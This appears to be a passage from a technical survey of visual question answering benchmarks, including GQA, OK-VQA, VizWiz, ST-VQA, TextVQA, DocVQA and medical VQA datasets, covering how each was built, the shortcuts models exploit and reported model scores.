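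The question-only model has the highest validity and plausibility of any system, so high scores on these two measures do not show that a system used the picture. Consistency separates the systems better, but a question-only model still reaches 68.7%. The grounding measure applies only to systems with attention, and the score depends on how they represent the image. BUTD and MAC scored about 80% with detected objects but 43% with a plain grid of image regions.

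Recent models are still inconsistent. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested VLMs on pictures of coloured blocks and trained them further to count the blocks of each colour. The counts improved, but the models did not reliably use them. When the counts were exactly right, accuracy on related questions was 99.4% from text and 40.8% from the picture of the same blocks.

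GQA's main flaw is that mistakes in its annotations carry over into the reference answers. *CHIRP* (2025) checked 100 random questions and found nine wrong references, which suggests an error rate of about 3% to 15% for the whole dataset. It concludes that models within 3% of each other on GQA may be equally good, and that most leading models were already that close.

### OK-VQA

Marino, Rastegari and colleagues (2019), in *OK-VQA*, noted that workers thought a child of ten or younger could answer over 78% of the original VQA questions they had rated. For OK-VQA, workers were asked to write questions that needed outside knowledge and would fool a "smart robot", and not to ask what was in the picture or how many of something there were. Many of the 86,700 questions did not follow these instructions, and a check by hand left 34,921. Snowy pictures had prompted many questions about the season,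 so the team removed questions until no answer was the most common response to more than five of them. They also dropped questions on which no two workers agreed, leaving 14,055.

Only five workers answered each question, so the scoring counts each answer twice to fit the VQA accuracy rule. An answer that one worker gave therefore scores about 0.6, and one that two workers gave gets full marks.

| System | OK-VQA score |
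|---|---|
| Question only | 14.9 |
| Search of Wikipedia articles only | 5.3 |
| MUTAN, a strong VQA system of the time | 26.4 |
| MUTAN with the Wikipedia search | 27.8 |

MUTAN's score on OK-VQA rose only from 23.6% to 26.4% when Marino and colleagues gave it a much larger image network. Without the image, it scored 14.9%. The best systems at the time scored about 72% on VQA v2. Marino and colleagues concluded that the picture is necessary and that the main difficulty is finding the right knowledge. That seems right on average, but their leading example can be answered without the picture. It asks "Which American president is associated with the stuffed animal seen here?", and anyone who knows where teddy bears got their name can answer Teddy Roosevelt.

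*Select, Substitute, Search* (2021) found that only 18% of OK-VQA questions clearly required detecting an object and then reasoning from an outside source. Another 7% required only reading text in the picture, and 12% asked for opinion or speculation. In addition, 48.9% of the test answers also occurred in training, and systems scored higher when restricted to common training answers. *Image Captioning for Effective Use of Language Models* (2021) explains that automatic shortening of words in the dataset's first version produced answers such as "poni tail", which a second version corrected.

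*Ground Then Rank* (2026) points out that large models increasingly learn the general knowledge needed for OK-VQA during training. A model may therefore now score well by remembering facts, without looking anything up. Researchers who want to test retrieval have moved to Encyclopedic-VQA (E-VQA) and InfoSeek, whose questions are about specific landmarks, species and other subjects with Wikipedia articles.

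### An audit of the newer knowledge benchmarks

Ma, Rayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks*, audited E-VQA and InfoSeek, though not OK-VQA. Each dataset comes with a collection of Wikipedia articles, and a system is meant to find the article on the subject of the picture and answer from it. Using a language model to compare the reference answers with the articles, they found that the articles did not support the answer for about 1% of E-VQA and 22% of InfoSeek. InfoSeek's answers came from the database Wikidata instead. For example, the reference answer for the elevation of the Wright Brothers memorial is 10 feet, a figure that does not appear in the memorial's article. A system that read the articles perfectly would still get such questions wrong.

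In E-VQA, 59% of questions were judged ambiguous, as were 47% in InfoSeek. For example, "How big can this plant become?" could refer to height or width, and a question about where an animal lives could call for a country or a continent.

The third problem is that most of the pictures show one dominant subject, so a system can retrieve the right article by comparing the whole picture with others, without working out which thing the question is about. The system still needs the picture to identify the subject, but the benchmark hardly tests whether it can connect the words of a question to a particular part of the picture.

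Ma and colleagues then repaired the questions and answers, and dropped InfoSeek items that two language models both found unsupported, keeping 81.7%. Two doctoral students given the right article text answered about 92% of a sample correctly. After the repairs, IBA's InfoSeek score rose from 34.5% to 42.4%, overtaking ReflectiVA, which rose from 37.3% to 38.1%. Wiki-PRF still led, but its advantage over IBA shrank from 10.4 points to 1.2. IBA comes from *Ground Then Rank*, which shares three authors with the audit, so it would be good for others to repeat the comparison.

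To test grounding, they put a second subject, such as another lake, beside the first and added a cue like "on the right" where necessary. On InfoSeek, the initial search ranked the correct article first for 43.1% of the original pictures, but for 14.7% when the added subject was of the same kind. IBA's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 21.4%. Part of the drop came from the layout, since a blank panel beside the picture lowered the search figure to 26.2%, but the second subject made the task harder still. People answered 86% of a sample correctly.

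OK-VQA has no fixed collection of articles, so the first of these faults can't arise there in the same form. Its COCO photographs also tend to show several objects. Ambiguity is a more likely problem, because its questions also have no fixed source to settle their answers.

### VizWiz

Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, built their dataset from an app through which blind people sent a photograph and a spoken question to sighted helpers. The app collected 72,205 questions over four years. Gurari and colleagues used only those whose askers had agreed to share them, and had workers transcribe the recordings to remove the voices. They discarded nearly 15,000 items, about half because the question was missing and the rest because they might have identified someone or shown something offensive. Ten new workers then answered each remaining question.

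VizWiz questions include "Does this foundation have any sunscreen?" and "What type of pills are these?", and the most common one is "What is this?" The askers have a reason to want the answers. Because they can't see the photographs, these may be blurred or dark, or miss the object altogether. Some recordings start late or catch background noise, which produces questions like "oven set to thanks?"

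VizWiz questions come from blind people asking about photos they took, which removes much of the visual priming in VQA, where people asked about clock towers because they could see one. Blind users usually know roughly what they are holding, but they can't choose a question to suit what the photo shows. Their questions also give fewer clues to the answer. Only 4.8% have a yes/no answer, compared with about 38% in VQA, and "What is this?" barely narrows the possibilities.

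The new regularity in VizWiz is that many questions have no answer. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photograph was too poor, or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the information. For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the workers chose one of these replies. In the main task, VQA accuracy treats these replies like any other answer, which has a large effect on the scores. The table shows scores for BUTD trained on VQA v2, before and after further training on VizWiz.

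| Type of answer | Share of questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 4.8% | 58.2 | 66.9 |
| Number | 1.7% | 7.1 | 22.0 |
| Unanswerable | 34.6% | 6.0 | 77.6 |
| Other | 58.9% | 14.3 | 29.4 |
| All | 100% | 13.4 | 47.5 |

Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from learning to answer "unanswerable", when each score is weighted by its share of the questions. On the "other" questions, the ones askers most needed help with, the system still scored under 30%. People scored 75% overall. The system started low partly because the two datasets have different common answers. Only 824 of the 3,000 most common answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most common in VQA v2.

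A program that always answered "unanswerable" would probably score close to 30% on VizWiz, so models can use this reply as a shortcut. The privacy filter also limits the benchmark, because it removed prescriptions, bank statements and much of the addressed mail, which blind people often need someone to read.

### Scoring the decision not to answer

VizWiz also has a separate task in which a system only predicts whether a question is unanswerable. The system gives each question a confidence that it is unanswerable, and the scoring ranks the questions by confidence. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of questions so far that are unanswerable, and recall is the share of all unanswerable questions found so far. The score is average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about 30%, roughly the share of questions that are unanswerable.

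An existing method for spotting irrelevant questions scored 30.6, no better than chance. A model given only the picture scored 64, and one given the question as well scored 71.7. The image clearly matters, although much of what the model picks up from it may be just blur or darkness.

Other researchers make unanswerable questions on purpose. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) uses UNK-VQA, which alters VQA v2 items by changing words, negating the question, or replacing, masking or editing the picture. It records why each question is unanswerable: several plausible answers, an unclear question, missing visual information or a need for specialised knowledge. These labels make errors easier to diagnose than in VizWiz, but the failures are artificial.

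A VLM's results depend on the prompt. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that these tests usually tell the model to look for unanswerable questions, so they don't show whether it would decline unprompted. A high rate of declining can also be meaningless. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also called nearly all ordinary VQA v2 questions unanswerable. Evaluations therefore need scores on both answerable and unanswerable questions, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found no system that exceeded 65% on both.

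*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) followed blind and low-vision people using an AI app in daily life. Of the 549 questions the researchers judged answerable, the app answered 56.6% correctly and 14.4% incorrectly, and declined 10.8%; most of the rest got partly right answers. Wrong answers are a more serious failure than declined questions because a user who can't see the picture can't easily notice them.

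## What does scene text add to the task?

Blind people who ask about their own photographs often need something read out, such as an oven's temperature or the value of a banknote. *Towards VQA Models That Can Read* (Singh, Natarajan and colleagues, 2019) reports that reading questions made up as much as 21% of those in an early VizWiz study. Biten and colleagues counted about 8,000 among the 1.1 million questions in VQA v2, or under 1%, so a system could do well there without being able to read. In 2019, Biten and colleagues introduced ST-VQA and Singh and colleagues introduced TextVQA, two datasets about scene text, which is the writing on signs, packaging, vehicles and other things in photographs.

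### Why a list of answers is not enough

Suppose the question is "What is the name of the shop?" and the sign says "Okafor & Lind". A classifier that picks from a list of common training answers will get this wrong even if its image network detects the sign perfectly, because the name won't be on the list.

Choosing from a list of common answers limits accuracy only slightly on ordinary questions. Singh and colleagues calculated that a system that always made the best choice from the 3,129 most common answers would score 88.9% on the VQA v2 validation split. On TextVQA, the best possible score is only 48.5%, even with a list of 8,000 answers, because names, prices and phone numbers rarely occur twice.

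Biten and colleagues tried longer lists of possible answers on ST-VQA. A classifier that always picked the right answer when the list contained it would get 32% of the test questions exactly right with 1,000 answers, 41% with 5,000, and 52% with all 19,296 answers from the training split. The classifier they trained scored 6.4%, 6.7% and 6.1% with these three lists. A longer list contains more of the right answers, but most of the added ones have hardly any training examples.

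Even with the right answer on its list, a system has to find the text in the image, read it, work out which piece the question is about, and decide whether to copy it or infer something from it. Singh and colleagues thought it "hopelessly implausible" that a single network would learn all this just from being trained on right answers, so they added a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program to read the text.

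### ST-VQA and its three tasks

ST-VQA has 23,038 images with 31,791 question-answer pairs. About 70% of the images come from Visual Genome and COCO-Text, a version of COCO with the text marked. The rest come from ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), VizWiz and several collections built for text-reading research. Biten and colleagues mixed sources because each collection has its own biases in what people photograph and how.

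A program kept only images in which it found at least two pieces of text, so that every question would have at least two possible answers. Mechanical Turk workers then wrote up to three questions per image, each with an answer that appears in the image. They could not write yes/no questions or questions that a person could answer without the text. Other workers answered the same questions, and where the two answers differed, the researchers checked the question and corrected it if necessary. Some questions have two reference answers because the researchers accepted both.

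Scoring against only one or two reference answers could be unfair, so Biten and colleagues collected ten answers for 1,000 of the questions. Most people agreed with the original answer in 84.1% of cases. The equivalent figure for TextVQA, which has ten answers for every question, is 80.3%.

The benchmark has three tasks, which differ in the words that a system receives along with the image and the question:

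- **Task 1** supplies 100 words for each image. They include the right answers to the questions about that image, text that reading programs found in it, words that suit the scene, and words that resemble the answer.
- **Task 2** supplies one list of 30,000 words for the whole dataset. About 22,000 are answers from the training and test splits and the rest are distractors.
- **Task 3** supplies no list.

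Task 2 is closest to ordinary VQA, since a classifier can use the list as its set of possible answers, while Task 3 is closest to real use.

### The 2019 competition

The ST-VQA contest, held for the document-analysis conference ICDAR, received eight systems from seven participants. The organisers added baselines that use the image but ignore the question. One returns the largest piece of text, on the theory that people tend to ask about it. Another returns the text its OCR program recognised with the highest confidence. A third searches the image for every word on the supplied list and returns the best match.

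| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTA (winner) | 0.506 | 0.279 | 0.282 |
| USTB-TQA | 0.455 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| QAQ | – | – | 0.256 |
| Clova AI OCR | – | – | 0.215 |
| Focus | 0.295 | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Best match from the list, question ignored | 0.171 | 0.073 | – |
| Most confident text, question ignored | 0.145 | 0.132 | 0.140 |
| Largest text, question ignored | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.128 |

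(Scores are ANLS, which gives partial credit for near-matches in spelling. The table leaves out three weaker entries.)

On Task 2, VTA gave exactly the right answer to 17.8% of the questions. The best systems on VQA v2 scored around 70% at the time, and Biten and colleagues cite this gap as a sign of how hard the new task was. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because VQA v2 has ten reference answers per question and ST-VQA has one or two, but that difference is much too small to explain a gap of about 50 points.

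VTA did as well without the list of 30,000 words as with it. Fewer than half of its answers in Task 2 were on the list, so VTA made little use of it. The organisers suggest that a list of that size is more of a distraction than a guide.

A low score in the table may not show that a system used the question. In Task 1, three of the six entries scored below a baseline that returned the best match from the list without using the question. In Task 3, returning the largest text was exactly right 7.2% of the time, compared with 18.1% for VTA. Nobody knows how many of VTA's correct answers came from choosing the largest text, but a program could get about two fifths of VTA's score that way without the question.

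Many entries could also give only short answers. USTB-TQA gave one-word answers to every question in Task 3, although 29% of the right answers have two or more words. Photographs from VizWiz were the hardest source.

### How TextVQA differs

TextVQA has 45,336 questions about 28,408 images, all from Open Images, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Singh and colleagues ran an OCR program on a sample from each category and took more images from the categories with a lot of text, such as billboards and whiteboards. Workers removed images without text and wrote one or two questions about each of the others. If they wrote two, the answers had to be different.

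As in the VQA dataset, ten other people answered each question, and the score is VQA accuracy. These workers could also flag a question as unanswerable or as not requiring reading, and the researchers removed questions that most of them flagged.

TextVQA differs most from ST-VQA in its answers. ST-VQA answers are always strings from the image, while TextVQA accepts any question that requires reading. For example, answering "Which team is winning?" requires reading the numbers on a scoreboard, but the answer is a team. For 39% of TextVQA questions, the answer contains none of the words that the OCR program found. Biten and colleagues note that this could be due to the questions or to OCR errors.

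Only 5.6% of TextVQA questions are yes/no questions, which account for much of the guessing on the VQA dataset. Always answering "yes" scores 4.5% on TextVQA, while people score 85.0%, about the same as on VQA v2.

### Misreading, choosing badly and missing the context

A system may answer a scene-text question wrongly because it misread the text, read it correctly but chose the wrong piece, or failed to connect the text with the right object or with a fact about the world. The score is the same in each case, so researchers estimate the causes by calculating the best score a system could reach with a particular OCR program.

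Singh and colleagues used Rosetta, an OCR program from Facebook, to read the text in TextVQA's images. Their system, LoRRA (Look, Read, Reason & Answer), can answer with either a word from a fixed list or one word that Rosetta found.

| What the system can do | Score on the validation split |
|---|---|
| LoRRA | 26.6 |
| Best possible, using only the text Rosetta found | 37.1 |
| Best possible, using only a list of 8,000 answers | 48.5 |
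| Best possible, using both | 67.6 |
| People | 85.0 |

LoRRA scores 58 points below people. For about 17 of those points, the right answer was neither on the list nor in Rosetta's output. For the other 41, the right answer was available but LoRRA gave a different one. Those 41 points can include reading errors as well as errors in choosing, because the calculation counts an answer as available whenever it is on the list. If the word on a sign is "Georgia", which is on the list, but Rosetta finds no text, LoRRA has to guess among 8,000 answers because of a reading error.

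Gómez and colleagues made the same calculation for ST-VQA with three OCR programs. The best possible ANLS was 0.47 with one research program, 0.52 with another and 0.74 with Google's commercial service. Google's output contained a word matching the answer for only 60% of the questions, partly because some answers are several words long. Their own system used Google's service and got 26% of the test questions exactly right. If the service did about as well on the test images, the system chose correctly on a little over two fifths of the questions for which the right word was available. In 2020, then, systems were making many errors both in reading the text and in choosing the answer from it.

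Later results suggest that reading errors account for more of the failures. In *Separate and Locate*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested one system on TextVQA with two OCR programs. The system scored 48.7% with Rosetta and 62.4% with Amazon's service. Kant, Batra and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Spatially Aware Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* that replacing Rosetta with Google's service raised a weaker system's score by only 2.4 points. The commercial services may differ in quality, but more likely, better reading helps most when a system is good at choosing which text answers the question.

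Connecting text with objects is harder to test in isolation. Kant and colleagues looked at questions with spatial words like "right" or "top", such as "What sponsor is to the right of the players?", which make up about 14% of TextVQA's validation questions. They built a system that restricts which items can influence one another based on their relative positions, such as whether one contains the other. On these questions it beat an improved version of the previous best system by 2.8 points, and by 4.6 points where the answer was among the words the OCR program found. This suggests that some errors came from ignoring the layout. The new system also had more trouble with misspelled OCR output, because it copied from the image more often and used the correctly spelled words on its list less.

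### Copying words from the image

LoRRA's classifier assigns probabilities to $N + M$ slots, where $N$ is the number of answers in the fixed list and $M$ is the number of words the system allows from the image. If one of the last $M$ slots has the highest probability, LoRRA copies the word in that slot. It can copy only one word, while 8.9% of TextVQA questions need several words from the image. Each of the $M$ slots corresponds to a position in the OCR program's list of words, so a change in the list's order can change the answer.

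*Iterative Answer Prediction with Pointer-Augmented Multimodal Transformers for TextVQA* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced M4C (Multimodal Multi-Copy Mesh), which solved both problems. M4C converts the question's words, the detected objects and the words found by OCR into vectors of the same length. The vector for an OCR word combines its meaning, characters, appearance (such as font and colour) and position. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then updates each vector using all the others.

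M4C builds the answer one word at a time. At step $t$ the network produces a vector $z_t^{\text{dec}}$, which represents the answer so far in the light of the question and the image. It uses this vector to score two kinds of candidate. The score of word $i$ on a fixed list of 5,000 common answer words is

$$y_{t,i}^{\text{voc}} = (w_i^{\text{voc}})^T z_t^{\text{dec}} + b_i^{\text{voc}}$$

and the score of the $n$-th word found in the image is

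$$y_{t,n}^{\text{ocr}} = (W^{\text{ocr}} z_n^{\text{ocr}} + b^{\text{ocr}})^T (W^{\text{dec}} z_t^{\text{dec}} + b^{\text{dec}})$$

The first formula has separate parameters, $w_i$ and $b_i$, for each word on the list, which the system learns from training answers that contain that word. It therefore cannot score a word that is not on the list. The second formula uses the same parameters for every word in the image. A word's score depends only on how well its vector $z_n^{\text{ocr}}$ matches the vector for the current step, so the formula works for a shop name that never occurred in training. This part is called a pointer network because its output is effectively the position of one of its inputs.

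M4C builds an answer in up to 12 steps. At each step, it adds the highest-scoring candidate to the answer and uses it as input for the next step. To answer "McDonald's burger", it can copy "McDonald's" from a sign, take "burger" from its fixed list of words, and then choose the marker that ends the answer.

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of their system separately on TextVQA's validation split. Representing each OCR word by its appearance, characters and position, as well as its meaning, raised accuracy from 31.3% to 35.7%. Building the answer over several steps raised it further, to 39.4%. OCR failure was a major cause of the remaining errors, as with a watch whose digits the OCR program had not detected.

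On ST-VQA's Task 3, scores rose quickly:

| System | Year | Test ANLS |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier in the ST-VQA paper | 2019 | 0.136 |
| VTA, the contest winner | 2019 | 0.282 |
| M4C | 2019 | 0.462 |
| Kant and colleagues' system | 2020 | 0.504 |
| *Separate and Locate* | 2023 | 0.717 |

The 2023 system starts from T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. The usual practice is to string all the words in an image together as though they formed a sentence, even when they come from unrelated signs, as in the four-sign example "Pepsi GATORADE Ford at&t". To address this, the system adds a marker after each piece of text, so that the network can learn which pieces belong together, and gives the network the distance between every two pieces. These two changes raised accuracy on TextVQA from 58.0% to 62.4%.

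### Shortcuts in reading questions

Guessing from the question alone works much less well on TextVQA than on the original VQA dataset. Singh and colleagues' question-only baseline scored 8.1% on TextVQA, while a similar baseline scored roughly 50% on VQA. They concluded that TextVQA has no significant bias that lets systems guess answers this way. Their baseline could only choose answers from a list and learned from about 35,000 questions. The T5-based system in *Separate and Locate* reached 12.0% from the question alone, so a model with more general knowledge can guess somewhat more answers correctly, though still not many.

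Language priors affect even systems that have the image. Fang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Escaping from Language Bias and OCR Error*, give the example of a system that answers "dell" to a question about a laptop's brand because "dell" often goes with "brand" and "laptop" in training. Their method first predicts roughly what the answer should mean, then uses this prediction to choose the words. Together, this step and a change in how the network combines its inputs raised M4C's TextVQA test score from 39.0% to 41.4%.

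A system can also answer with the most prominent text in the image. The ST-VQA contest baselines included choosing the largest text. On TextVQA, Singh and colleagues tried the word that the OCR program found most often in the image, which is a good guess for the brand on a box of crayons. This scored 9.8%, compared with 7.7% for a random word from the image. Questions about websites had another weakness in ST-VQA's Task 1. Many photographs carry their photographer's web address, and the contest organisers found that this strongly favoured one answer.

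Sometimes the scene gives the answer without any reading. One of ST-VQA's sample questions is "What does the red sign say?", and the answer is "Stop". Gómez and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving people 1,000 test questions under three conditions:

| What people received | ANLS | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Question and image | 0.85 | 78.2% |
| Question and image with all text blurred | 0.21 | 18.8% |
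| Question and a list of the words in the image, without the image | 0.52 | 37.5% |

With the text blurred, people still got almost a fifth of the questions right by recognizing logos, familiar signs and the like. More importantly, people who had only the words found by OCR (last row) got nearly half as many right as those who had the image. Gómez and colleagues explain that people can often tell from the question what kind of answer to look for. If it begins "What is the price of" and the list contains only one number, that number is the answer.

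A question-only baseline can't detect a system that answers from just the question and the OCR words, because those words come from the image. Such a system will look well grounded, because its score drops sharply when researchers remove the image. To detect it, researchers need a baseline that receives only the question and the OCR words.

*Separate and Locate* reports how its system's score on TextVQA changed as the system received more kinds of input. With the question, the OCR words and the words' positions, it scored 56.2%. Adding the words' appearance raised the score to 61.3%, and then adding the objects in the scene raised it by only about one more point, to 62.4%.

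The test shows that a system can score in the fifties on TextVQA with almost no information about what the text is written on, but it doesn't establish that the questions can be answered without the scene. In Gómez and colleagues' study, people did twice as well with the image as with the list of words, though ST-VQA's questions differ from TextVQA's. The 2023 system also scored more than 20 points below humans on TextVQA, and questions that depend on the scene may be among those it missed. The pattern resembles the 2015 results, in which the picture helped people far more than it helped the classifiers.

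### Documents, charts and current models

DocVQA applies the same test to documents. It has 50,000 questions, scored with ANLS, about 12,767 images of forms, letters and other papers from the library of the University of California, San Francisco. *VL-RouterBench* (2025), a benchmark for choosing between VLMs, describes DocVQA's aim as going beyond extracting text to interpreting layout, handwriting and other elements of the page. It also describes ChartQA, which has 9,608 questions written by people and 23,111 generated from chart summaries. Later benchmarks are narrower. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (2025) asks about checkboxes, where the answer depends on a tick mark that is not part of any word, and *ViInfographicVQA* (2025) asks about Vietnamese infographics, sometimes several at once. OCRBench combines material from 29 datasets, including questions about scene text, according to *Focus-then-Context*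 (2026).

VLMs now do very well on single documents, and they read the pixels directly, without a separate OCR program. Singh and colleagues' doubt about a single network learning to read was reasonable for the networks of 2019, but it has not held for much larger ones trained on far more data. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the developers of one of these models, gives the following scores:

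| Model | DocVQA, reasoning first | DocVQA, little or no reasoning | OCRBench, reasoning first | OCRBench, little or no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 96.5 | 97.1 | 875 | 920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6 | 94.0 | 866 | 872 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 764 | 750 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 89.6 | 810 | 787 |

(DocVQA is in ANLS, multiplied by 100. OCRBench is out of 1,000.)

Some of Qwen3-VL's lead may come from the form of its answers, since ANLS gives nothing for a correct answer inside a long sentence. At this level there is little left to measure. *NEXT* (2026) reports 97.28 on DocVQA for a model with 8 billion parameters, against 98.11 for people. Its breakdown by type of question shows where models still lag:

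| Type of question | People | NEXT-8B | Qwen3-VL (235B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms | 98.3 | 98.2 | 98.4 |
| Tables and lists | 97.8 | 97.1 | 97.9 |
| Handwriting | 97.2 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Figures and diagrams | 97.6 | 95.0 | 93.4 |
| Images within the document | 97.4 | 96.7 | 92.6 |

Qwen3-VL matches people on forms and tables but scores four to five points lower than they do on diagrams and images, where finding and copying a string is less likely to be enough to answer the question.

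Longer documents are much harder. *SynthDocBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.4 on DocVQA and 45.1 on a benchmark whose documents average 47.5 pages, although the two benchmarks use different scoring rules. It also compares models given the page images with models given only the recognised text, a baseline that scene-text datasets need. The recognised text was enough for much of the complex material. But on questions that require reading a chart, accuracy was 29.7% with the text and 45.7% with the images, so those questions test more than reading words.

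A model that can read text in an image may still not use it properly. *VoQA* (An, Jiang and colleagues) took questions from five datasets, including TextVQA, and printed each question on its image like a watermark, with no separate text input. It tested seven VLMs, six of them small open models with at most 7 billion parameters. All seven did considerably worse than when they received the question as text. Some described the photograph and ignored the question, and others copied the question out without answering it. For a picture of roadworks with the question "Where will these things eventually be seen?", only the one large commercial model gave the right answer, "road". Telling the models to look for the question helped somewhat, and supplying the output of an OCR program helped more, but scores stayed below those for questions given as text. The models generally transcribed the question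 more accurately when they went on to answer it correctly, so part of the problem was still reading.

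## What do medical VQA datasets ask, and how sound are they?

Checking whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung takes medical training, so the makers of a medical dataset can't hire hundreds of online workers and can rarely afford ten answers to each question. The survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) names the cost of experts' time as a main reason these datasets are small. It adds that a lesion may take up only a tiny part of the image, so a system has to pick up fine detail. *BPI-MVQA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that medical images often come without boxes marking the lesions. This makes it hard to reuse methods such as BUTD, which starts from objects detected in photographs.

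Errors are also more serious. Lin and colleagues imagine systems that answer some of the questions doctors now phone in to radiologists (27 calls a day on average, by one count), give a second opinion, or explain a scan to a patient at home. The patient, like a blind person asking about a photograph, could not easily notice a wrong answer.

### What the questions are about

| Kind of question | Example | Reference answer | Dataset |
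|---|---|---|---|
| Modality (type of scan) | What imaging method was used? | Doppler ultrasound | VQA-Med 2019 |
| Plane | Which plane is the image shown in? | Axial | VQA-Med 2019 |
| Organ | What is the organ system? | Gastrointestinal | VQA-RAD |
| Presence of a finding | Are regions of the brain infarcted? | Yes | VQA-RAD |
| Position | What is the location of the mass? | Head of the pancreas | VQA-RAD |
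| Diagnosis | What abnormality is seen in the image? | Ovarian torsion | VQA-Med 2020 |
| Medical knowledge | What is the function of the rightmost organ in this picture? | Breathe | SLAKE |

Some medical VQA questions are far harder than others. A layperson could learn to tell an ultrasound from an X-ray in an afternoon, but recognising a twisted ovary takes a specialist. Because an average score combines both kinds of question, a model can get a respectable score while being poor at diagnosis.

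The datasets also differ in how their makers produced the questions, which affects what a score can show.

| Dataset | Images | Questions | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (2018) | 315 | 3,515 | Clinical trainees |
| SLAKE (2021) | 642 | 14,028 | Doctors, partly from a prepared list |
| VQA-Med 2019 | 4,200 | 15,292 | A program, using patterns from VQA-RAD |
| PathVQA (2020) | 4,998 | 32,799 | A program, from captions |
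| PMC-VQA (2023) | 149,000 | 227,000 | Generated from captions |
| OmniMedVQA (2024) | 118,010 | 127,995 | Generated from 73 existing datasets |

### Questions from clinicians

For VQA-RAD, Lau and colleagues took one image from each of 315 patients: 104 of the head, 107 of the chest and 104 of the abdomen. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices, but they used a single slice to keep the task simple. Fifteen volunteers, mostly medical students who had finished their main hospital rotations, wrote questions as if asking a colleague. Each question had to be answerable from the image alone and have only one correct answer.

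Each volunteer then reworded another volunteer's questions, once freely and once by filling in a template. Fewer than half of the 3,515 questions are original: 1,515 are original, 733 are free rewordings and 1,267 are template versions. The whole effort took about 60 hours of specialists' time. Among the original questions, the answer is "yes" for 405 and "no" for 406.

A score on VQA-RAD therefore measures how well a model answers the questions doctors in training ask about a scan. Lau and colleagues expected senior doctors to ask different questions. For example, a junior trainee may ask whether there is a pneumothorax (air in the chest outside the lung), while a senior doctor can already see it and wants to know its size, which affects whether to treat it invasively.

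For SLAKE, experienced doctors chose questions from a prepared list or reworded them, and the question types were balanced to avoid bias. About half of the 14,028 questions are in English and the rest are in Chinese. SLAKE also includes outlines of the organs and lesions in each image and a knowledge graph, which lists about 2,600 facts in each language, such as that the heart promotes blood flow. To answer the question in the table above about the rightmost organ, a system has to identify the organ from the image and know what it does.

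The outlines let researchers check whether a model can find the thing a question is about. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) used them to create 418 requests such as "Locate the liver." The same can't be done with VQA-RAD because nobody has marked the organs on its images.

SLAKE's weakness is that its set of answers is predictable. Kang, Yang and Li (2026) report in *Location-Aware Fine-Grained Representation Learning for Medical Vision Foundation Models* that only two answers in its English test split never occur in training. A model trained on SLAKE can score well by choosing among answers from the training set, so a high score reveals little about how it would handle an unfamiliar finding.

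### Questions made from captions and labels

VQA-Med was a yearly contest that ran from 2018 to 2021 as part of ImageCLEF, a series of competitions in image analysis. For the first contest, a program turned the captions of figures in biomedical papers into questions, and two people checked them. Lau and colleagues objected that people could not understand some questions, and that the figures included composites and 3D reconstructions that doctors rarely use in patient care. The 2019 organisers switched to MedPix, the teaching archive that supplied VQA-RAD's images, and modelled the wording on the questions that VQA-RAD's volunteers had asked. In 2020 they narrowed the contest to abnormalities and kept 330 that each occurred at least ten times.

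PathVQA covers pathology, the study of diseased tissue. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extracted pictures and captions from textbooks, used a program to turn the captions into questions, and had people check the results. They wanted to approximate the certification exam of the American Board of Pathology. About half of the questions are yes/no, with 8,145 "yes" and 8,189 "no" answers. Many of the questions still read like captions. One asks what has been removed from the lower half of each specimen so that the brain's surface is visible (the meninges). A pathologist looking at the specimen would hardly ask this, and the question describes the picture so fully that someone who knows anatomy can answer without seeing it.

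PMC-VQA also builds questions from captions, but on a larger scale, using figures from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. All of its questions are multiple-choice, according to *Structure Causal Models and LLMs Integration in Medical Visual Question Answering* (2025). A caption may mention things that aren't visible in the figure, such as the patient's history or a lab result, so a score on caption-based questions partly measures agreement with the author's text.

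OmniMedVQA draws on existing datasets that cover 12 kinds of imaging. When the source is a label such as "pneumonia", the model only has to pick that label from a list, so a good score shows that it recognises many kinds of image and condition, but not that it can answer the questions a doctor would ask.

Kang and colleagues took a publicly available subset of 8,797 OmniMedVQA questions, removed the answer options, and dropped the questions that had only one possible answer, which left 6,241. So roughly three in ten of the subset's questions could not be used to tell whether a model had used the image.

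The answer options also affect accuracy. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) describes a dataset of CT and MRI questions made by fitting expert labels into templates. When "no pathology" appeared more often as an option, the accuracy of medical models fell steadily, while that of general-purpose models stayed fairly stable. The paper suggests that medical models tend to assume that something is wrong with the patient. A benchmark with few healthy scans would reward that assumption.

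### Questions from examinations and reports

MedXpertQA takes its questions from specialist examinations, and only some of the questions include images. Lau and colleagues considered using exam questions for VQA-RAD in 2018 but decided against it because these questions often require knowledge beyond the image, such as how common a disease is or what treatment comes next. A high score on MedXpertQA is good evidence of medical knowledge and reasoning, but it is harder to say how much of the score comes from reading images.

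ReXVQA is much larger, with about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, generated from radiologists' reports. Its size makes sampling error negligible, but mistakes in turning reports into questions don't average out in the same way. Even a model trained on the questions without the X-rays has scored well on it.

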